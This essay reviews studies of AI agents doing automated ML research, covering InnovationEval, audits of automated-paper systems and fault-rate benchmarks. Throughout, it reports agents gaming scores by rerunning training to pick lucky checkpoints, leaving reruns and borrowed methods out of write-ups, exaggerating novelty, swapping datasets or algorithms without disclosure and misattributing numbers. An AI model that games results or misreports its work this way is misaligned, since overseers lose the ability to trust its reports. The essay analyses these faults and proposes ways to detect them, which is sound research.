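Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. A method could train the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test examples. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Before training, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper it could not change later, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. Another check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly reruns of the same method in the hope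 of a luckier score.

For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. Because that made it validation data, they used an automated audit for the later tests, in which an AI model invents new situations and judges the target's behaviour. The chosen methods also beat the untrained model in almost every case on the audit.

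For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted each idea only once, while the agents could see a score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, and a second attempt might well have fixed that. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The result shows that a long search with feedback beats a single proposal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the agents had better ideas.

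The main experiments used open models with only two to seven billion parameters, though the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the audit score of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The loop was optimising that audit, so the 65% is a visible score rather than a hidden one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

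The methods also made the target models worse at following instructions, which the safety score did not measure. Performance fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check on general ability, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten runs.

### What a better score leaves out

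A score doesn't show how many attempts the agent made to get it. A gain of two standard deviations is fairly good evidence if the agent tried only one change, but the best of thirty useless changes would show a gain of about that size by luck alone. Karpathy's results file and Anthropic's records contain the full count, but a reader who hears only "11% faster" or "0.97" can't take the number of attempts into account.

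A better score also doesn't explain why a change worked. AI Engineer's guide to automated experimentation distinguishes between improving something against a fixed objective, finding a repeatable pattern, and explaining that pattern. Autoresearch does only the first. Its agent can rewrite any part of the training code, but many of its experiments adjust existing settings, as Karpathy conceded in the Hacker News thread. In AutoResearchExam, the share of rounds in which agents only tuned settings ranged from 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

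Without knowing why a change helped, it is hard to predict where else it will work. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a smaller batch size improved the score. The original recipe allowed only 20 updates to the model in five minutes, while halving the batch size, the depth or both allowed between 38 and 133. The smaller batch may have helped only because the model got more updates before time ran out. That advantage could disappear on a faster machine or in a run lasting several days, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. To find out whether the extra updates explain the gain, a researcher would have to train both versions for the same number of updates. The keep-or-discard rule gives an agent no reason to run that experiment, because it would not lower the five-minute score.

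## InnovationEval: repeated runs missing from the write-up

Karpathy's agent only had to lower a number, and it recorded every attempt in a file. Researchers usually want a new method, an explanation of how it works, and evidence that it beats existing methods. Epoch AI asked agents for all three in InnovationEval, a test it published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents made very little progress but wrote papers implying that they had succeeded.

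### A method to rediscover

Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage after a language model has learned from a large body of general text, when it is trained on tasks such as science questions or programming problems. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

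Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as a yardstick. Human researchers published this technique in January 2026, and neither model had seen it. An agent could do well by rediscovering SDPO or by finding something else as good. This design is sensible because at least one good answer was known to exist.

SDPO improves on a common technique called GRPO. In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each question and gets a reward for each attempt, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so every token of the right answer gets a value of +0.75 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.25. A wrong answer may contain only one bad line, but GRPO penalises all its lines equally. If all four attempts fail, every value is zero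 and the model learns nothing from the question.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present SDPO, a training method that gets more information from each failed attempt. They show the model its own attempt again with feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same question, and recompute each token's probability. The value of a token is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. A token that falls from 0.6 to 0.1 gets about −1.8, while a token whose probability stays the same gets zero. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the wrong part of the answer. SDPO scored 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO, and 48.8% compared with 41.2% on programming problems.

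### How 35% became 15%

Epoch expressed each agent's result as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing technique. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times, the share fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance in any useful sense, and Owen's full report of the same title puts its share at 2%.

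An invented example shows why training time matters. Suppose the existing technique scores 60 after five hours and SDPO scores 70. A new method takes twice as long per training step, so it needs ten hours to complete the same number of steps. It then scores 63.5, which is 35% of SDPO's ten-point gain. At five hours it scores only 61.5, or 15% of the gain. It gains the other two points in the next five hours, and the existing technique might also have improved with that extra time. Hübotter and colleagues also compare methods by training time. In their chemistry test with the model Olmo3-7B-Instruct, SDPO reached 68.0% after one hour, while GRPO had reached 56.7% after five.

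Training time may not account for the whole drop in Sol's share. The 15% covers only what Owen and Bye call the "in-scope portion" of the method, and they also exclude any improvement the agents got by repeating runs.

### The transcripts beside the write-ups

Both agents struggled to make progress and began rerunning nearly identical training. Repeating a run is normally good practice, but these agents did it to get a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores.

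A person who had only the write-ups would have learned very little of this.

| | Transcripts and results | Fable 5's write-up | Sol's write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Both agents repeated near-identical runs, knowing that this inflated the score | Passing mention, for some measures only | No mention |
| Origin of the method | The agents' reasoning showed that they were building on existing work | Barely acknowledged | Barely acknowledged |
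| Effect of the new mechanism | Little | Detailed description of the mechanism | Detailed description of the mechanism |

Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes the omission harder to catch than an invented score. For example, a write-up might say, "With the correction term, the model reached 66.5%, compared with 65.0% for the baseline." That sentence is accurate even if 66.5% was the best of ten runs of the method. A reader who traces the number will find it in the right file, next to the right code and settings, and repeating the run with the same seed will give roughly the same score.

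The reader can expose the selection by counting the runs in the job scheduler's records, which the agent doesn't write. Testing the claim about the mechanism requires an ablation, which is a run with the mechanism switched off and everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, the mechanism described in such detail didn't affect it. Checking the claim of novelty requires a literature search, and the reader can use the agent's own reasoning to decide where to look.

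### The best of ten identical runs

Suppose a new method has no effect. Its runs average 65.0, the same as the baseline, and vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores follow a normal bell curve, a single run has about a 16% chance of reaching 66.0 or more. The chance that ten runs all stay below 66.0 is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%. An agent that runs the method ten times therefore has about an 82% chance of at least one result that looks like a gain of a point or more.

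On average, the best of the ten will score about 66.5. The expected gain from selection depends on the number of runs:

| Identical runs | Average lead of the best run over a typical one, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The first few reruns add the most, so an agent doesn't need many. A run in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If the runs in InnovationEval were of similar size, ten of them would have used 8% of an agent's budget. A lead of 1.5 points would be more than 40% of SDPO's 3.6-point advantage on science questions and tool use, which is larger than Sol's share even on the generous assessment. So if the runs are noisy, an agent can easily reach a yardstick of a few points by picking its best run. The one-point standard deviation is invented, though, so this example doesn't show how much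 of either agent's score was luck.

Disclosing the repeated runs would mostly keep readers from being misled. If the write-up said "best of ten runs, which averaged 65.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0", readers could see that the method did nothing. They need the spread as well as the number of runs, because a lead of 1.5 points would be real if the runs normally differed by only a tenth of a point. In this example, the average of the agent's ten runs is accurate to about 0.3 points and shows no improvement, but the agent reports the maximum instead.

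A reader who has only the winning version can run it five more times with new seeds. Those runs will average close to 65.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.45 points. The reader has to report all five, because keeping only the best would repeat the selection.

A held-out test is the right remedy for overfitting to a validation score, but it does not replace the fresh runs. A lucky training run can produce a model that really is better, and that model will also do better on new questions. Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible for a company that wants one good model to release. It becomes misleading when the conclusion is about the method, because the next person to use the method will get an ordinary run.

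A few fresh runs can expose a large false gain, but confirming a small real one takes many. With a standard deviation of one point, it takes 32 runs on each side before a half-point difference equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. At 24 GPU-hours a run, that is 1,536 GPU-hours, about half of what Epoch gave each agent. Half a point is also roughly 15% of SDPO's 3.6-point advantage. An agent with a small improvement may not have enough compute to confirm it, and its write-up should then leave the question open.

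Human researchers also select which results to report. Hübotter and colleagues give the highest score that each method reached within one hour and within five. One variant of GRPO has the same score on biology questions at both points, 49.8%, which would happen if its best checkpoint came in the first hour, even if its scores later fell. Reporting the highest score slightly favours the method whose scores vary more. But the researchers disclose this rule, apply it to both SDPO and GRPO, and show the spread across three seeds in their charts, so a reader can allow for it.

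### Models that already knew the method

Between the design of the test and its publication, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the method. Testing them could therefore no longer show whether they would have invented the method, but the task should have been much easier for them.

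Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. In its account of the work, it did not mention SDPO or say that it had started from an existing method, even though it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" during the work. Owen and Bye believe memorisation explains most of its score. A manager who read only Astra's account might well have concluded that an AI had discovered a competitive training method by itself.

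Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented one substantive change as its main novelty, although the change contributed little to the score. In another experiment, Epoch gave the original Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the score in the original paper.

Owen and Bye take this as evidence that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. That is compatible with OpenAI's account of Sol, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The company says that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, choose processors and run the post-training script for another model. Running a script that works is easier than rebuilding a method from a description, where a small mistake can make a good idea look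 useless. Fable 5.1 may have abandoned SDPO because of such a mistake. An agent's negative result therefore needs checking as much as a positive one, since the code may have been wrong.

### Cheating, confusion or incoherence

Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, but they leave open how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence.

Confusion about statistics is the least convincing explanation, because an agent that calls its runs a way to "fish" for checkpoints, and recognises that they inflate the score, understands the effect of picking the best one. It may still have misunderstood the task. Epoch wanted a better method but also set a score to beat, and an agent that took the score as the goal could regard the best checkpoint as a legitimate result. This would explain the reruns fairly well, but it explains their omission from the write-ups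 less well, because an agent that thought they were legitimate would have had no reason to leave them out.

Incoherence could explain that gap. A long project has many separate steps, and an agent drafting the paper may not go back to the notes where it explained the reruns. Agents also learn to write from published papers, which describe a mechanism at length and seldom list every run. Sol didn't mention the reruns, which is consistent with either incoherence or deliberate hiding. Fable 5 mentioned them in passing, which fits incoherence, since an agent set on hiding them would presumably have left them out entirely.

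Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Epoch could state in the instructions that gains from repeated runs do not count. If the reruns stopped, misunderstanding would be the likely cause. Epoch could also require the write-up to state the number of runs behind each score, and check it against the logs. An agent that had merely forgotten would look up the number and report it, while a false number would be strong evidence of deception. The score is inflated in every case, so the explanation makes no difference to someone deciding whether to adopt the method. It does matter for prevention, because clearer instructions would help a confused agent much more than a dishonest one.

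### One task and a few attempts

InnovationEval covers only one task so far, so its percentages are poor estimates of how well agents invent methods in general. The ranking of the two agents is especially doubtful. The AI company Prime Intellect also removed internet access when it had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 was one of two models that did far better than the rest, and the models differed in how well they interpreted noisy results. From that test alone, one would have expected Fable 5 to do well on Epoch's test.

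SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success, and the comparison leaves out the ideas that other researchers tried and dropped in the same period. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet might also have fallen far short of it. Epoch's result shows that the agents did not match a good paper, but not that they are worse than the average researcher.

Broader tests support the general finding that agents struggle to invent methods. None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, found that current agents are far from reliably surpassing methods designed by people, and that they are better at tuning than at invention. In another Epoch study, six models tried 11 tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for the lead, but Mantell and Stewart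 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that models fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

These other tests don't measure how often agents leave reruns or sources out of a write-up. InnovationEval is too small to give a rate, but the problem is very unlikely to be rare on tasks like this one. Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their results, and all four models that had to produce their own method made it look newer or more useful than it was.

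## Automated-paper systems: faults visible only in logs and code

Epoch asked the agents in InnovationEval to write papers, but other systems exist mainly to produce them. A few papers from these systems have passed peer review at workshops of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They designed tests to expose four common research faults, then checked whether a reviewer could spot the faults in the finished papers.

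### From a prompt to a paper

Given a person's research idea, Agent Laboratory reads the literature, writes a plan, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results and drafts a report. A person can comment at any stage or let the system run alone. After each experiment, a language model scores the attempt from 0 to 1, and the system continues from the attempt with the highest score.

The AI Scientist v2 needs only a description of the task. It writes an "idea file" with a proposed experiment, then explores variations in a tree, where each branch has its own plan, code and results. A language model compares the branches and picks one to develop further or report. The system then writes the paper and reviews its own draft. Both systems produce a paper, code and logs.

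### How the audit provoked each fault

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

The audit first examined how each system chose benchmarks, because researchers can make a method look good by testing it on easy datasets. Each system had to choose four datasets from a list of twenty. The datasets had random names and appeared in random order, but the list included the best previous accuracy on each, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. Choosing by list position is careless,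 but it doesn't make the results look better, since the order was unrelated to difficulty.

The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets. When the list included previous scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed those scores. It chose before running any experiments, so it can't have picked easy datasets to hide a weak result. It probably picked them simply because their scores were high.

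Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, where a method benefits from test answers it should not have seen, by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. Even a program that had worked out the hidden rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, because its correct answers on the flipped examples would count as mistakes. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels.

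Neither system did so in 20 runs each, but some scores still exceeded the limit. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs, and 97.5% and 80.3% in two others. The code showed that in these five runs it had used only part of the supplied data or generated new data. The perfect scores very probably came from new data, because a random sample of the supplied test set would still contain many flipped labels. In one run with a limit of 70%, Agent Laboratory tested on a subset and reported 71.0%. That excess could easily be luck, since chance moves a score on 500 examples by about two points. In another run with the same limit, it created its own dataset and scored 66.0%.

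According to its logs, Agent Laboratory changed datasets to make training or prototyping faster. That may be a sensible reason for a first trial, but neither of its papers disclosed the change. Some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left out a change of dataset. A reader would see a score of 100% beside a previous best of 80% and might well think the system had made a breakthrough.

To test how systems choose a metric, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures. One weights each string by its number of different shapes, so a correct answer on a string with four shapes counts four times as much as one on a string with a single shape. The other does the same for colours. They could lower one measure more than the other by flipping labels only on the strings with the most shapes or the most colours. A system that consistently reported only the higher measure would be choosing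 its metric to look good.

Agent Laboratory's choice of measures mostly depended on their order in the instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the more flattering one in those runs, but three cases are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a person who had asked for a particular measure would still have received a different one.

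The last test checked for selection after the fact, which means choosing among finished experiments by their test scores instead of their validation scores. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and gave the original and reversed versions to the part of each system that selects the best experiment.

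| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them, but The AI Scientist v2 then picked the experiment with the worst validation results almost half the time. This is good evidence that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much they inflate the results in a typical paper. Validation and test scores rarely disagree so sharply, and a careful person might also distrust an experiment that did well on validation and then scored badly on the test. As with the repeated runs in InnovationEval, the inflation would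 depend on how many attempts there were and how much they varied.

### What a reviewer can detect

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, review the papers. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. They told the model which fault to look for, and it judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

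| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, paper alone | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78.3% |

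The reviewer did no better than chance when given only the paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair for data leakage, because neither system had committed that fault and the researchers added it by hand. They describe editing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no sign of it. The result for selection after the fact is more informative, because the systems do choose among several experiments, and a paper that presents only the chosen one gives a reviewer little reason for suspicion.

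Logs and code improved detection of every type of fault, but the reviewer still missed a third of the selection cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a particular fault. This reviewer would catch 78 of them and flag 270 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. It could still help an editor decide which papers a person should examine. The study did not test human reviewers, who might do better with the same files but would need much longer to read them.

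Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers. Their results support this fairly well, but also imply that someone has to check the reviewer's accusations.

### The results presented in May 2026

Shah presented the findings at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May 2026, and they reached a wider audience as a story about dishonest AI. A notice by Library Learning Space (2026), which relays a report in the journal *Science*, lists two violations, making up data and "p-hacking", which it defines as running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. The talk covered the results of the 2025 paper, so it does not count as a second audit.

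"Making up data" here means that the systems generated their own datasets, not that they typed in scores without running anything. The 100% would be in the result files, because a run really produced it, but the paper attached it to the wrong dataset. The fault is therefore closer to misattribution than to invention, and a reviewer would have to read the data-loading code to find it. *Science*'s term is still defensible, because readers are misled about what the system tested. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for research integrity, also counts undisclosed data as fabrication. In its task on classifying variable stars, where the baseline is about 0.78, an unusually high score without disclosure of additional data is enough to count as fabrication.

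The p-hacking charge is based on the selection test. Both systems run many experiments and choose one using test scores, but their developers built them to do this, so an agent need not have decided to conceal anything. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* goes further, reporting that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper gives more ordinary reasons for what the agents did, such as saving time or filling a gap when the idea file named no dataset.

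Developers of both systems largely accepted the criticism. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings deserved to be taken seriously and that such systems already carry warnings about human oversight. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist v2, said his team does not advocate publishing its output as it stands. But a researcher who oversees such a system only by reading its paper carefully would have the same information as a reviewer given the paper alone.

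The audit used both systems with their default models, with one exception. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2, so the researchers replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the audit with newer ones. Newer models may well be better at following instructions to use the supplied dataset. Hiding the test scores until the system has chosen an experiment is a simpler remedy for the selection problem, and it doesn't depend on the model.

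### Summaries written from summaries

A system's own agents can also leave logs unread. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a pipeline with six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents proposed ideas and hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. The agents passed their work to one another as files in a shared folder.

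The pipeline repeatedly reported success despite clear failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation of results, which relied on report files written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. The writing step also exaggerated the novelty and scope of the work, with phrases such as "the first ever paper" in a field.

An invented example, based on a bug in a real project, shows how agents can report a failed run as a success. A program is supposed to learn to swing up a pole and balance it, but the bug gives it a reward of zero whatever it does. The log contains thousands of zeros. In its report file, the coding agent writes that training finished and that the program became better at predicting what the camera would see next. Both statements are true, since the program can learn to predict images without rewards. The evaluating agent reads this file, finds no problem and marks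 the experiment as successful. The writing agent reads the evaluation and describes a promising new way to control a pole.

In this example, the first summary left out the zeros, and the later agents could recover them only by opening the log. No agent made up a number, and checking the paper against the evaluation would show perfect agreement. Trehan and Chopra therefore recommend having a program check the raw logs and statistics directly, or strictly instructing the evaluating agent to use them instead of the reports.

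A log may be the agent's own summary of what it did. After each session, Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code write a short "session log" of the work completed, the decisions made and the files changed. These logs helped the agents remember earlier work, but a reviewer also needs the output that the software recorded automatically.

### What became of the four projects

The pipeline attempted four projects, and one became a published paper.

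| Project | Question | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Can players of the card game Hanabi learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners? | The agents wrote placeholder code and kept returning to an outdated software library | Failed during implementation |
| WM-1 | Can a program plan better if it learns a model of an unpredictable environment while it plans? | The coding agent replaced the planning method, and the test was too easy to show a difference | Failed at evaluation |
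| WM-2 | Can a program learn a better model of its surroundings from the meaning of images than from their pixels? | The standard method used for comparison did not work | Failed at evaluation |
| AS-1 | Do inconsistent answers reveal an attempt to get around a model's safeguards? | The detection method failed, so the agents studied why | Published |

In WM-1, training completed less than 1% of the planned steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler algorithm, but kept the original algorithm's name. Both the new method and its competitor then avoided every accident in the test environment, so the result could not show which was better. In WM-2, the standard method received the zero rewards described above and performed 95% below its published level, so even a poor new method could beat it.

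The evaluating agent caught both failures. It pointed out that WM-1's algorithm name was misleading and rated WM-2's fidelity to the plan as "low". So a summary doesn't always hide a failure from the next agent, and an explicit evaluation step can be worthwhile.

The successful project went less smoothly than its publication suggests. AS-1's first experiment showed that the detection method did not work, and the revision agent sensibly turned the project into a study of the failure. The method missed between 85% and 98% of the attacks, largely because well-trained models refuse them in nearly identical words. The agents did not flag degenerate outputs or statistically insignificant results until people intervened. To meet the conference deadline, the team also cut the number of evaluations to two. The first drafts understated the limitations, and people edited the paper to tone down its claims.

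The paper then went to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer recommended acceptance, and the paper passed a check of its code. The reviewers saw a version that people had already corrected, so their approval is weak evidence of what the pipeline would have submitted on its own. People also stopped most of the failed experiments. The study explains how errors get through, but it covers only four projects and has no systematic count of faults, so it can't establish how often they do.

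### How often the faults occur

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* supplies rates, and for newer models. Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding software each attempted 100 research tasks once, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, and the other thirty had a score to improve. An AI judge with access to the code, logs, data and report examined each run for 45 kinds of fault. These are its results for analysis and writing:

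| Fault | Stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion does not follow from the method or results | Analysis | 77.5% |
| Agent notes contrary evidence but ignores it in the conclusion | Analysis | 60.8% |
| Agent presents a bug or noise as a finding | Analysis | 52.4% |
| Conclusions without proper statistics | Analysis | 51.9% |
| Missing or weak comparison methods or ablations | Analysis | 46.8% |
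| Attention only to favourable data | Analysis | 32.2% |
| Invented results | Analysis | 15.6% |
| Exaggerated findings or concealed failures | Writing | 78.1% |
| Missing limitations that undermine the findings | Writing | 62.2% |
| Claims that nobody can trace to the code or logs | Writing | 60.5% |
| Invented methods or citations | Writing | 39.0% |

The most common fault, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then delivered the report without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's heating and cooling needs with 22.4% less error than a neural network, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent noticed this and called its headline finding "uninterpretable" in the review section, yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. A reader could catch this case without logs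 by reading past the abstract.

Other faults can be found only by checking the files. One report described a cross-check based on a catalogue of 44 passages from two historical texts, but the agent's code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the work full marks.

These rates are probably too high. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program normally rejected assessments with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the judge had to try again and find at least five more. These requirements may well have led it to count minor weaknesses as established faults, and human papers might also look poor if judged the same way. The judge did have to give specific evidence for every problem, which offers some protection against this. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on a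 scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53.

Comparisons between models are more dependable, because the same judge examined them all. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two Claude models, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7 Max. Exaggeration and unsupported conclusions were among the ten most common faults for every model. Readers of a report from one of the strongest agents should therefore worry more about whether the experiment justifies the conclusion than about made-up numbers.

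### Finding the evidence in the files

A complete log can still be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted research, planted errors in research claims and asked auditing agents to find them using the records of the work. Auditors based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than the reviewer in Luo and colleagues' study, still missed some. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments, and no single record linked it to the claim.

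A system can instead keep those links from the start. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Xcientist, which specifies in advance the code, comparisons and files that each stage of a project must produce. Across three research topics, between 3.6% and 16.7% of Xcientist's accepted claims did not match their cited sources, code or experiments. These rates were lower than those of three other systems in every comparison. Wang and colleagues audited their own system, so an independent check might be less favourable.

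## Into the Unknown: real numbers credited to the wrong experiment

Few agents keep such links between claims and evidence, so someone who doubts a number in a finished paper usually has to look for its source in the agent's files. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) released those files for 135 agent-written papers, along with an audit of each paper's integrity. Only 21 papers passed. A second team then examined the files and concluded that most of the unsupported numbers were real values credited to the wrong experiment.

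### Fifteen problems and an integrity audit

Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to fifteen papers and listed what a good follow-up would have to show. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents attempted every problem. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet, and had no time limit. It had to submit a paper, the code behind it and the logs.

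The agents' instructions included the integrity rules, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of detailed questions. Of the 21 submissions that passed the integrity questions, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. None came from the other six agents. No submission passed the whole assessment, which also covered completeness and the scientists' own standards.

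A submission had to pass every integrity question, of which there were about 18 on average. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of questions at random, about 30% of flawless submissions would fail. But this strictness doesn't explain most of the failures. If the pass mark had been 90% of the questions, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the same three agents.

The judge found that the paper and code didn't match in 90 submissions, that numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and that 68 claimed work the agent never completed. Some of these faults began well before the agent wrote the paper. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at each of two settings, but its program for launching the runs included only one setting. The agent then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed "41/41" runs complete while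 four planned runs were missing.

### Misattribution or invention

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined all 540 of the judge's gradings, question by question. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of those about hard-coded results, where an agent types a number into the program instead of computing it. Typical failures were a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the log recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

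Two of the researchers also labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the 211 real results, 158 were traceable to the right source, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. The researchers had deliberately included many numbers that their checking program had approved. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but misattributed.

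| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for a single seed, or a different kind of error |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of another experiment |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

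The 1.57 is a reason for caution about the 81%. An agent is unlikely to have copied a circuit's overhead from a timer, so the match may be a coincidence, and the agent may have invented the number or calculated it without saving it. Such coincidences are common, since 88% of reported numbers still matched something in the files after the researchers slightly altered their last digits. Most invented numbers would therefore also match something, and the labelling rules would count them as misattributed.

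The 0.9992 is much better evidence of misattribution, because the file contains the same measure for a neighbouring run. Misattribution recurs in these papers, but the 81% probably overstates its share. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agents may have computed others while writing, so their absence does not prove that the agents invented them.

Other studies use "fabrication" for both faults. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any discrepancy between a paper and its code or results. A fabrication rate based on that definition would include the baseline's fidelity reported for the wrong method, even though a real run produced that number.

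### Why searching the files fails

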